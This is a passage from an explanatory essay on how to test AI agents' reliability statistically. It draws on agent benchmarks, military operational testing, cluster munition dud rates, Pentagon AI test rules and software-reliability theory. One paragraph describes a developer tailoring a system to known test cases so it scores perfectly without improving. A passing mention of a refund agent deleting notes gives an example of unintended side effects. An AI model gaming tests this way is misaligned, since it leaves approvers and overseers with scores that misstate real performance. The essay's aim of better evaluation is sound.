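Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints" of the runs, which record details such as the tools an agent used and the number of steps it took. This method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. Counting passes and failures detected none, because the success rate had not changed. A tester can use fingerprints to notice that an agent's behaviour has shifted, but an approver who cares about outcomes would still have to find out whether the shift causes failures.

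### Repeated runs and new tasks

AgentAssay's trials repeat the same scenario, so its verdict applies to that scenario. The shop's 299 trials have to be 299 different requests. Suppose the agent fails all requests that involve gift cards, which make up 2% of the total, and no others. If the shop tests the agent once on each of 299 random requests, the agent has a 0.2% chance of passing. If the shop instead picks 20 random requests and runs each one 15 times, the agent has a 67% chance of passing all 300 runs.

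Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formula. If a tester runs M tasks N times each, the variance of the measured success rate is

τ²/M + q/(NM).

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and q measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Repeating the same tasks shrinks only the q term. For a fixed budget of NM runs, the q term is constant, and the τ² term is smallest when every run uses a new task.

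In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as if each were on a different task gave 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of 2.9. The 400 runs gave about as precise an estimate as 47 runs on different tasks would.

Repeated runs show whether an agent that has solved a task will solve it again. An agent may solve far more tasks at least once than it solves every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro made three attempts at each of 107 tasks. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one all three times.

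Better models may give much more consistent results from one round of tests to the next. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports three rounds in which agents diagnosed the causes of faults. Agents using the weaker model, Luna, had mixed results on 32–36% of the cases, solving them in some rounds but not in others. For agents using the stronger model, Sol, the share was 7–8%. One agent using Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three rounds, so the impression of a buyer who saw only one round could have depended on which one they saw.

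Less encouragingly, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Both results can be right, because a small model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent on that task. Luna could solve nearly all the cases that Sol could, so its weakness appeared as inconsistency instead. Consistency also depends on the kind of work. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on one category of task and steadier on another, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse.

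None of this changes the number of trials the shop's certificate needs. A single run on a randomly chosen request can fail because the request is hard or because the agent happened to do badly that time, and the overall failure rate includes both. The shop can repeat the failed requests to find out which cause is more common. If most of them succeed on another attempt, a retry might help, as long as something can detect the failure before the money goes out.

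### Certifying the most frequent answer

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, February 2026) describes a method that uses the variation between runs. Mouzouni had models answer each question ten times, grouped equivalent answers and ranked the groups by frequency. Mouzouni then recorded the rank of the first acceptable answer for each question in a calibration set of up to 500 questions with known answers.

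Conformal calibration uses these ranks to provide a guarantee for new questions. Suppose there are 499 calibration questions and one new question from the same source. If the tester sorted all 500 by the rank of their first acceptable answer, the new question would be equally likely to land in any position. The tester therefore takes the 450th-lowest rank in the calibration set as a threshold. The new question's rank has at least a 450/500, or 90%, chance of being at or below it, however biased the model is. If the threshold is 1, the most frequent answer is enough, and if it is 2, the user needs to see the top two.

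Sometimes none of the ten answers is acceptable, so the method can attach a warning that the right answer may be missing. A justified warning counts as a success under the guarantee. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the selections for GPT-4.1 contained an acceptable answer for 83.8% of questions, short of the 90% target. Counting justified warnings raised the figure to 98%, but the warning appeared on 88.6% of questions. Mouzouni acknowledges that the warning is blunt, and users would probably learn to ignore it.

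The reliability level, an estimate of how often the most frequent answer is acceptable, is more useful to an approver. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Lower bounds at 95% confidence were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the estimates. The highest figure is somewhat suspect because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers on that test.

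All the experiments were single-turn, meaning the model received a question and gave an answer. The reliability level also applies to a vote among ten answers, whereas a refund agent acts once. The shop could have the agent draft ten decisions and carry out the most frequent one, but it would then have to test that whole procedure on complete cases.

Mouzouni also tried to save money by stopping once the leading answer was clear. A rule that remains valid under continuous checking needs at least 53 answers at 95% confidence, even if they all agree, but the budget was only 20 answers. A fixed-size test could stop after nine if it was applied after each new answer, but used this way it no longer certified anything. In practice, this test used about ten answers per question, the same number as the standard procedure.

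### Comparing two good options

An approver may also want to know which of several agents, or which way of running one, is best. This can take far more trials than checking a limit. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines when repeated runs can establish whether it is best for an agent to retry, verify its work or hand over to a replacement after a task has gone wrong.

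The method was tested on simulated actions with known success rates, so that its conclusions could be checked. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, the method certified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per action. When the best action led by six points, the method certified it less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action.

The method awards a certificate only if the observed lead exceeds twice a margin of error derived from Hoeffding's inequality. With three actions, 512 runs each and 95% confidence, the required lead is about 14 points, so a true lead of six will almost never qualify. Lowering the requirement to six points takes about 2,700 runs per action. The requirement is high partly because Hoeffding's inequality is cautious. For success rates near 50%, a standard comparison of two proportions would detect a six-point gap roughly half the time with 512 runs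 each. That is much better than 0.1%, but still too unreliable for choosing a supplier.

The study also shows why agreement between repeated tests is a poor substitute for a success rate. On 12 failed computer tasks, Xu and colleagues checked whether separate sets of runs ranked the same actions first. With one run per action, the results for GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 85.4% of the time, but the selected actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Whenever the sets agreed, all the actions had failed and therefore tied for first place.

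### A lot of bullets and a stream of requests

When an inspector accepts a lot of bullets, all the bullets already exist. The inspector can draw from any part of the lot, so a random sample protects the buyer even if the factory has hidden its worst bullets at the bottom. The lot is also finite, so a smaller sample is enough. Ruling out ten or more defective bullets in a lot of 1,000 takes a clean sample of 258, instead of the 299 needed to rule out the same defect rate in an unlimited supply. Checking all 1,000 would leave no statistical uncertainty.

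The shop cannot sample next month's requests because customers have not sent them yet. It can draw 299 requests at random from last year's records, and if the agent handles them all correctly, the shop has good evidence about how the agent would handle last year's requests as a whole. The transport assumption is that this result also holds for future requests, and a larger sample from the same records does not support it. Conformal calibration has the same weakness, because its guarantee requires new questions to come from the same source as the calibration questions.

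Factories face a version of this problem when they judge a continuing process. *Types of Sampling Plans*, a page of SAS's statistical software documentation, separates plans for a single finite lot from plans for a continuing series of lots. The figure of 299 belongs to the second type because it assumes an unlimited supply of trials. But a factory inspector normally takes a fresh sample from each new lot, while a shop that tests its agent once and then switches it on has accepted every future lot based on the first. Unlike the munitions inspector, the shop doesn't use up what it tests, so it can run many more trials, as long as it can find requests that resemble those the agent will receive.

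## Operational testing: making the test resemble real use

The M16, a new rifle that American soldiers carried in Vietnam, often jammed in combat. After early trials, the Army had switched to a gunpowder that left more residue, and many soldiers had no cleaning kits. A failure rate from those trials could have been accurate for clean rifles firing the original powder and still not have applied to the rifles used in Vietnam.

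Congress set up an independent testing office at the Pentagon in 1983, after the M16 malfunctioned and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The office, called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, assesses whether weapons are ready for combat before they go into mass production.

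### From working parts to successful missions

Developmental testing helps engineers find out whether a system meets its specifications. Specialists usually run it under controlled conditions and fix what breaks. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the complete system in realistic conditions, against people who play the enemy and try to win. The test measures whether the soldiers accomplish their mission.

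The two kinds of test can give very different numbers for the same weapon. Suppose an anti-aircraft missile hits its target in 95% of developmental firings. In the field, the launcher is ready 90% of the time, and the crew spots the aircraft soon enough in 80% of attacks. If these events are independent, the crew shoots down 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of attacking aircraft. Improving the missile's hit rate to 99% would raise that figure only to 71%, whereas better crew training might raise it much more.

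Operational testers also have to be independent of the people who want the weapon approved. Each US military service has its own operational test organisation, and the Pentagon's operational test office approves the test plans for the programs it oversees and evaluates the results. US law keeps the manufacturer's staff out of operational tests of major weapons, except in roles they would also fill in combat. Otherwise, a manufacturer's technician could adjust a radar between firings and make it look more reliable than it would be in combat.

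An operational test of the refund agent would include the shop's real order database, the clerks who take over difficult cases, customers who write confusing messages, and fraudsters. A supplier's demonstration with tidy requests is closer to a developmental test.

### Building an operational profile

The operational profile is a standard way for software engineers to describe real use. John Musa, who worked on software reliability at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out the method in the early 1990s. The tester lists the groups of people who will use the system and the operations each group will perform, then estimates how often each operation will occur.

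The shop can start by sorting last year's requests by features that might affect the agent, such as the payment method, the reason for the return and whether the customer disputes the amount. It needs to count how often features occur together as well as how often each one occurs. If 10% of requests involve gift cards and 5% are disputed, the two might coincide in 0.5% of requests, or in 5% if every dispute is about a gift card.

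Old records also need correcting because they leave out customers who gave up waiting for a clerk but might write to an agent that answers at once. The mix of requests in January, when people return Christmas presents, may be very different from the mix in June, so the shop should calculate the failure rate for several plausible mixes.

The simplest way to sample from the profile is to draw requests at random. But if disputed requests make up 5% of the total, a random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them. If the agent's true failure rate on disputed requests were 10%, an estimate from those 15 would have a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, making it nearly useless.

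The shop could instead test 150 routine and 150 disputed requests, then weight the two failure rates by 95% and 5%. If the agent fails on 0.5% of routine requests, the standard error of the overall rate stays just under 0.6 points, about the same as with random sampling, while the standard error for disputed requests falls sharply, to 2.4 points. However, the shop cannot simply count failures and apply the zero-failure formula, because the sample no longer has the same mix of requests as real use.

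Stored requests are also limited because a customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply. Once the agent writes something the clerk did not, the rest of the stored conversation no longer makes sense. The tester then needs people, or a program that simulates them, to play the customer. Simulated customers may be more patient and spell better than real ones, so the shop should compare their messages with those of real customers before trusting the results.

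Opponents are harder to test for because they change the profile on purpose. Suppose one request in 10,000 last year contained a forged receipt of a kind that fools the agent. A random sample would almost certainly miss it. The risk might be small enough to ignore if such forgeries stayed that rare, but fraudsters who discover the trick will use it as often as they can, so last year's frequency is a poor predictor of next year's. For these cases, the shop can hire people to attack the agent and report how much effort each successful attack took, separately from the failure rate for ordinary customers.

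### One agent, two failure rates

Suppose a supplier has tested two agents, A and B, on a clothing shop's requests, and a furniture shop wants to buy one of them. The furniture shop gets more disputes and partial refunds, but each agent's failure rate on each kind of request is the same at both shops.

| Kind of request | Clothing shop's mix | Furniture shop's mix | Agent A fails | Agent B fails |
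|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple return | 80% | 55% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Partial refund | 15% | 25% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Disputed amount | 4% | 15% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Gift card | 1% | 5% | 8% | 2% |

Agent A's overall failure rate, weighted by each shop's mix, is 0.55% at the clothing shop and 1.36% at the furniture shop, so it meets a 1% limit only at the clothing shop. Agent B's rates are 0.60% and 0.80%, so it meets the limit at both. The supplier's test correctly ranks A slightly ahead, but the furniture shop should buy B.

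If the supplier publishes the agent's results for each kind of request, the furniture shop can estimate how well the agent would handle its own requests without running a new test. It would weight each result by how often it receives that kind of request. The estimate still assumes that a dispute over a sofa is about as difficult as a dispute over a shirt.

### Spreading a few trials over many conditions

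A missile test may allow only a few dozen firings, far too few to try every combination of weather, terrain, target and jamming. Testers therefore use designed experiments, which vary several conditions at once according to a plan. A small version for the refund agent has three conditions with two settings each, and the plan tests only four of the eight combinations.

| Test condition | Payment | Customer | Order record |
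|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card | Polite | Complete |
| 2 | Card | Angry | Incomplete |
| 3 | Gift card | Polite | Incomplete |
| 4 | Gift card | Angry | Complete |

Every setting appears in half of the four conditions, and every pair of settings from different factors appears together once. If the shop runs 75 different requests under each condition, it can compare 150 gift-card requests with 150 card requests, then use the same 300 results to compare angry customers with polite ones. Testing the three factors in separate experiments would take 900 requests to reach the same precision.

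The saving depends on the assumption that no particular pairing of customer and payment affects the agent's performance in its own right. Incomplete records occur only with an angry card customer or a polite gift-card customer. If the agent does worse under those conditions (2 and 3), the cause may be the incomplete records or the pairings, and testers cannot tell which from these four conditions. The plan also never includes an angry gift-card customer with an incomplete record, so it would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present.

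Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings for any two conditions. These tests are useful for finding faults that depend on one or two conditions. But they do not reproduce how often each combination occurs in real use, so the share of them that fail is not the failure rate customers will experience. To estimate that rate, the shop has to measure or model the failure rate under each combination and weight it by the operational profile.

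### Dud rates of cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters many small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Those that fail to explode, called duds, can kill people years later. Failure is easy to define and each shell provides dozens of trials, so testers should be able to measure the failure rate reliably.

Manufacturers have claimed that 2% to 5% of cluster submunitions fail to explode, but mine clearance specialists have often reported 10% to 30%, according to a Congressional Research Service background report on cluster munitions. When the US decided to send cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023, the Pentagon put their dud rate at no more than 2.35%, citing five tests between 1998 and 2020. A shell with 88 submunitions would leave about two duds at 2.35%, and between 9 and 26 at the rates clearance specialists reported.

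These figures cover different weapons. The M85, an Israeli-designed submunition with a self-destruct fuze, allows a closer comparison because its test and war figures are for the same design. About 1% failed in Norwegian test firings. A 2007 study published by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing organisation, estimated from strike sites in southern Lebanon that about 10% failed during the 2006 war.

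Much of the gap comes from differences in the ground. An impact fuze needs a hard enough blow at a suitable angle, and mud, snow or branches can soften the landing. Test ranges tend to be flat and firm, which also makes it easier to find and count duds. The Congressional Research Service lists the submunition's age, the air temperature and how the weapon is delivered as further influences. For example, if a shell opens too low, some submunitions may hit the ground before their fuzes arm.

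Suppose a submunition fails 2% of the time on firm ground and 20% of the time on soft ground. A test on firm ground will measure a dud rate of 2%. If half the shells in a war land on soft ground, the dud rate will be 11%, and firing another 10,000 submunitions on the same test range will not reveal the higher rate. The 88 submunitions in a shell are also released at the same height and land on similar ground, so a test of 50 shells includes 4,400 submunitions but samples those conditions only 50 times.

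The field figures have their own errors. A clearance team can count the duds it finds, but it usually has to estimate how many submunitions fell. Teams also go where duds are a known problem, which can raise the estimated rate, while missing duds lowers it. These errors may explain some of the difference between 2% and 30%. It is hard to attribute the whole gap to them, though, because the M85's estimated dud rate in Lebanon was about ten times its rate on the range.

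A 2008 Pentagon policy addressed this problem by setting a limit that covered the conditions of intended use. From the end of 2018, the US would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded across the range of environments where it intended to use them, so a result from firm ground alone would not be enough. In 2017, the Pentagon dropped the deadline and kept its older stock because too few replacements were available.

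### US rules for autonomous weapons and AI

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic operational testing to show that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt (Army Recognition, *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*).

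The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published while the update was pending, recommends tightening the existing definitions. The choice affects testing because, under a narrow definition, the directive's review can cover a drone but not the software that chose its target.

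The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, gives more detailed instructions for testing AI. It requires testers to evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. They must measure how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it does things it was not supposed to do. The second measurement would catch side effects like the refund agent's deleted notes.

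The manual separates data into four sets. Developers use a training set to build the model and a validation set to adjust it. They share a third set with the testers so both can measure the finished model the same way. The fourth, the independent test set, contains no examples from the others, and the developers never see it. It must represent real operations and include unfamiliar situations, and it should allow for erroneous inputs.

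The secrecy matters because a developer can fix every failure on a shared test without making the system better at anything else. If the refund agent's supplier sees 500 test requests and adds a special rule for each one the agent gets wrong, the agent will score 100% on them and may still fail as often as before on new requests. Even a secret set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who learns the score after each version can gradually tailor the system to the set. Under the manual, testers should keep expanding the independent set.

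Testers must also define what counts as enough testing. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether features occur together in the test as they do in real operations. The second measure would reveal if a test included gift cards and angry customers but never both in the same case.

The manual tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. It also tells them to check whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. That check may be the most useful for an agent whose steps nobody can forecast. A shop could run it by planting wrong refunds and timing how long the clerks take to stop them.

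But the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and other advanced types. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for that are the most mature. The manual says it will cover the excluded types once their test procedures mature, but the version on the Pentagon's directives website is still the original from December 2024.

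Generative systems on the Pentagon's oversight list still fall under its general rules for operational testing, but these AI-specific procedures do not cover them. Some of the procedures would be hard to apply anyway. A tester who buys access to a commercial language model usually cannot inspect its training data, so they cannot confirm that the model has never seen the independent test set's contents. Newly written test cases would reduce the risk that it has.

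Meanwhile, the military is using such models in combat. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran.

### Test coverage and approval task by task

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically, such as drones and robotic vehicles. It excludes business software and decision aids, including the refund agent, but several of its methods apply to any agent. The guidebook warns that if nobody can inspect how a component works, nobody knows how it will perform in untested scenarios, and it treats test coverage as one of the main challenges.

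Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a test includes, and it depends on whether situations are weighted by how often they occur. If all situations count equally, almost every test has low coverage. Eight conditions with four settings each give 65,536 combinations, and 1,000 tests can include at most 1.5% of them. But most of those combinations may hardly ever occur. If the 200 most common ones account for 95% of what customers will ask, testing those 200 gives 95% coverage when weighted by use, and the shop can decide whether to send the remaining 5% to a clerk.

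Testers can also estimate how much they have missed, even if they have no complete list of situations. In a method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, they count the kinds of request that appear exactly once in a random sample and divide by the sample size. If 1,000 requests include 30 such kinds, about 3% of future requests will be of a kind that the sample did not contain. The estimate assumes that future requests come from the same source, and it depends on how finely the shop sorts requests into kinds. It does not show how the agent will handle the untested kinds.

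Task-based certification, another of the guidebook's methods, means approving a system only for particular tasks. Similarly, passing a driving test for a car does not entitle a person to drive a lorry. The shop could approve the agent for routine refunds after 299 clean trials and leave disputed refunds to clerks until the agent has a separate record on them.

This protects the shop if the mix of requests changes. With failure rates of 0.5% on routine requests and 10% on disputed ones, a rise in disputes would create more work for the clerks but hardly affect the agent's failure rate. But something has to sort the requests, and sorting errors can raise that rate. If disputed requests make up 5% of the total and one in ten of them reaches the agent by mistake, its failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.55%. If customers learn that they get money faster by not mentioning a dispute, many more disputed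 requests could reach the agent. Each kind of request also needs its own trials, so approving five kinds at the same limit takes about 1,500 clean trials instead of 299.

The guidebook also includes performance growth curves, which track how a system improves as developers fix it. In one widely used model, the total number of failures after n trials is λn^β. If β is below 1, failures become less frequent. Suppose a team sees 16 failures in the first 400 trials and 32 in the first 1,600. Four times as many trials produced twice as many failures, so β is 0.5. The average failure rate over all trials is 2%, but under the model the current rate is β times the average, or 1%.

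A developer can use the curve to predict how much more work it will take to meet a limit. The curve is weaker grounds for approval, because it assumes that improvement has been smooth and that the latest fix has not broken anything. For approval, the shop should choose a final version and test it on new requests.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth estimated in his memo that the cuts would save $300 million a year, and he described the functions he was cutting as redundant, non-essential and not required by law. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to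 field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of civilian posts later rose to 45. The military services still have their own test teams.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the changes in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30. It found that they had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields. Ending a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

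The number of weapons programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain all of the drop, since some programs had finished testing and others had merged or ended. A greater worry for realistic testing is that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route to the field as of February 2026. Its staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. This is only weak reassurance, because fewer people are looking for such problems.

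Hegseth has defended moving faster by arguing that delay is also dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. A soldier waiting for a better drone may die because a test took another year. But fielding the drone sooner reduces operational risk only if it works in combat, which operational tests are meant to check.

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, extended this approach to AI in a strategy dated January 9. The strategy counts test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid use and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board therefore cannot waive the testing that Congress requires, but it could probably waive the parts of Manual 5000.101, a department document, that go beyond the law. The strategy also calls for the military to have the latest models within 30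 days of their public release, and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

The strategy relies on experiments in the field instead of long tests before release, with feedback from users within days. The advantage is that the users and conditions are real. But errors can do harm while the evidence is being collected, and users report only what they notice. A hurried analyst may mistake a targeting model's errors for ordinary results.

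Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they criticize the Pentagon for not building enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. They also argue that rushed testing can slow adoption, because people in the field stop using systems they have learned not to trust.

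### Removing the public reports

On July 30, 2026, the testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official told reporters that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found on August 17 that many of the files still opened for anyone with the address, and published its own collection of links.

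That concern is plausible, because a single report may disclose little, while 25 years of them could show which faults keep returning. But adversaries have had years to copy the old reports, so removing the links now does little to protect that information. The argument is stronger for future reports.

Critics see the removal as part of a wider retreat from oversight. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that public reports help ensure the military fixes critical faults. US law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report that can be distributed without restriction, and POGO cites a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. The office can already put sensitive details in a classified version. Without the public version, outsiders who hear that a weapon passed its test cannot easily find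 out who operated it, what the opposing side was allowed to do, or which conditions the testers left out.

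## Very low failure rates and the limits of direct testing

A realistic test can still be too short to support the claim an approver wants to make. By the rule of three, an approver needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests. The refund shop's limit for database leaks is one in a million, so showing that an agent meets it takes about three million trials without a leak.

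The shop can run many copies of its agent at once, so three million trials are more feasible than three million missile firings. At about 3 cents each, as in Bhardwaj's trials, they would cost about $90,000. Finding three million different requests would be harder, since the shop's customers have probably never sent that many, and so would grading the results. A person who spent two minutes on each case would need about 50 working years. Importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, can reduce the number of runs, but the testers need some idea of which situations are dangerous.

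For systems that run continuously, engineers usually set the limit per hour. A system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of running t hours without a failure. At aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, this probability falls to 5% after about three billion hours, or 342,000 years for a single unit. Even an airline fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century without a failure to reach that total. It would also have to keep the same software throughout, since a change could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

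### Shortcuts that fall short of one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. They considered a system that is allowed to fail in only one of every billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

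One possible shortcut is to extrapolate a program's failure rate from how fast it falls as developers fix bugs, as with the growth curves in the Pentagon's guidebook. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. A trend line through these results implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. But each successive bug appears less often and so takes longer to find. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, and this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the six measurements it is based on.

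Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program, run all three, and use the output that most of them agree on. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if a misunderstanding shared by two teams makes their versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would rate the system about 300 times safer than it is. Showing directly that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system, so majority voting does not shorten the test.

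Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept much weaker targets or give up on showing by experiment that a system meets the strong ones, and they found neither option appealing.

### The chance of another clean run

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by asking how likely a system that has just completed n trials without a failure is to complete another n without one.

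A confidence level cannot answer this, because it describes a testing rule. The answer requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over failure rates that expresses what an assessor believed before the test. A uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Under this prior, the chance of n clean trials is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

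By the same calculation, the chance of 2n clean trials is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next n trials are clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1).

This probability is just over one half for any large n. After 299 clean trials it is 50.1%, and after three billion it is still about 50%. A record therefore has to be much longer than the period of use it supports. For a 99% chance that the next 1,000 requests go without a failure, the shop would need about 99,000 clean trials.

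The result depends mostly on how much probability the prior puts on failure rates close to zero. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more there than the uniform prior does, and raises the chance from 50% to about 71%. Rates above 50% hardly affect the result, because a few hundred clean trials all but rule them out. The uniform prior may still look too pessimistic, since it gives those rates as much probability as the rates below 50%, and no supplier would sell an agent that failed that often.

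To be much more certain, the assessor needs a good reason, apart from the test, to believe that the system very rarely fails. Littlewood and Strigini looked for one in growth models, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining such evidence with testing supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of one failure in a billion hours.

### Targets that tests can reach

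Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest". A modest level can be good enough for a system that seldom has to act. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets one series of failure limits for functions needed no more than about once a year, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use. The zero-failure formula gives the test length needed for each limit at 95% confidence.

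| Level | Limit on failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Limit on failures per hour | Clean years needed for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 34,200 |

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The recommendation makes more sense when reliability is measured per demand than per hour, because a laboratory can simulate 30,000 demands but cannot run a test for 34,000 years.

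Nuclear engineers have used such tests on reactor protection software, which shuts down a reactor when it detects dangerous conditions. At Sizewell B, a British power station that started up in 1995, the targets discussed ranged from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000. A demand might begin with a burst pipe or a failed pump. Testers simulate how the sensor readings would change, feed them to the protection computer, and check whether it orders a shutdown in time. To support the weaker target of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence, they need 4,603 demands without a failure.

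This works because a demand is short, the right response is clear, and real demands are rare. If a reactor needs the software once a year, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means an average of one missed shutdown in 1,000 years, and a separate backup system can reduce the risk further. Infrequent use also shortens testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing for their one-in-a-billion target would take about 1.3 years if a system received one input a day and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second. They did not find this very reassuring, since a flight-control computer must handle ten or more inputs a second continuously.

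A refund agent is more like the reactor software than flight control, because it handles separate requests that a tester can simulate. The shop could demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 by counting failures in simulated requests, but its limit for leaks is 100 times stricter, at one in a million.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can support a stronger claim with the same number of trials if they have other evidence about the system, but such evidence rarely makes anyone certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who has some doubt about her claim about a system's failure probability. Suppose she is 99% sure that the system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. If she can say nothing about the other 1%, the system might in that case fail on every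 demand. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be about 1%, 1,000 times the rate she claimed. Testing without failures helps by making such a bad system implausible.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines partial beliefs with test results. An ordinary Bayesian assessment needs a complete prior, but few people have beliefs about failure rates precise enough to supply one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then takes the least favourable result across every prior that fits them, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

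Suppose she can defend just one statement, that with probability θ the system never fails. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, may be spread over failure rates in any way. After n successful trials, the chance that the next one fails is the chance of n successes followed by a failure, divided by the chance of n successes.

A perfect system adds nothing to the numerator. A system with failure rate p adds p(1 − p)^n, weighted by its prior probability. This is small if p is very low, because the system rarely fails, and also if p is high, because the system would almost certainly have failed already. It is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it equals about 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. The numerator is therefore at most about (1 − θ)/(en). The denominator is at least θ, because a perfect system passes every trial. So the chance that the next trial fails is at most roughly

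(1 − θ)/(θen).

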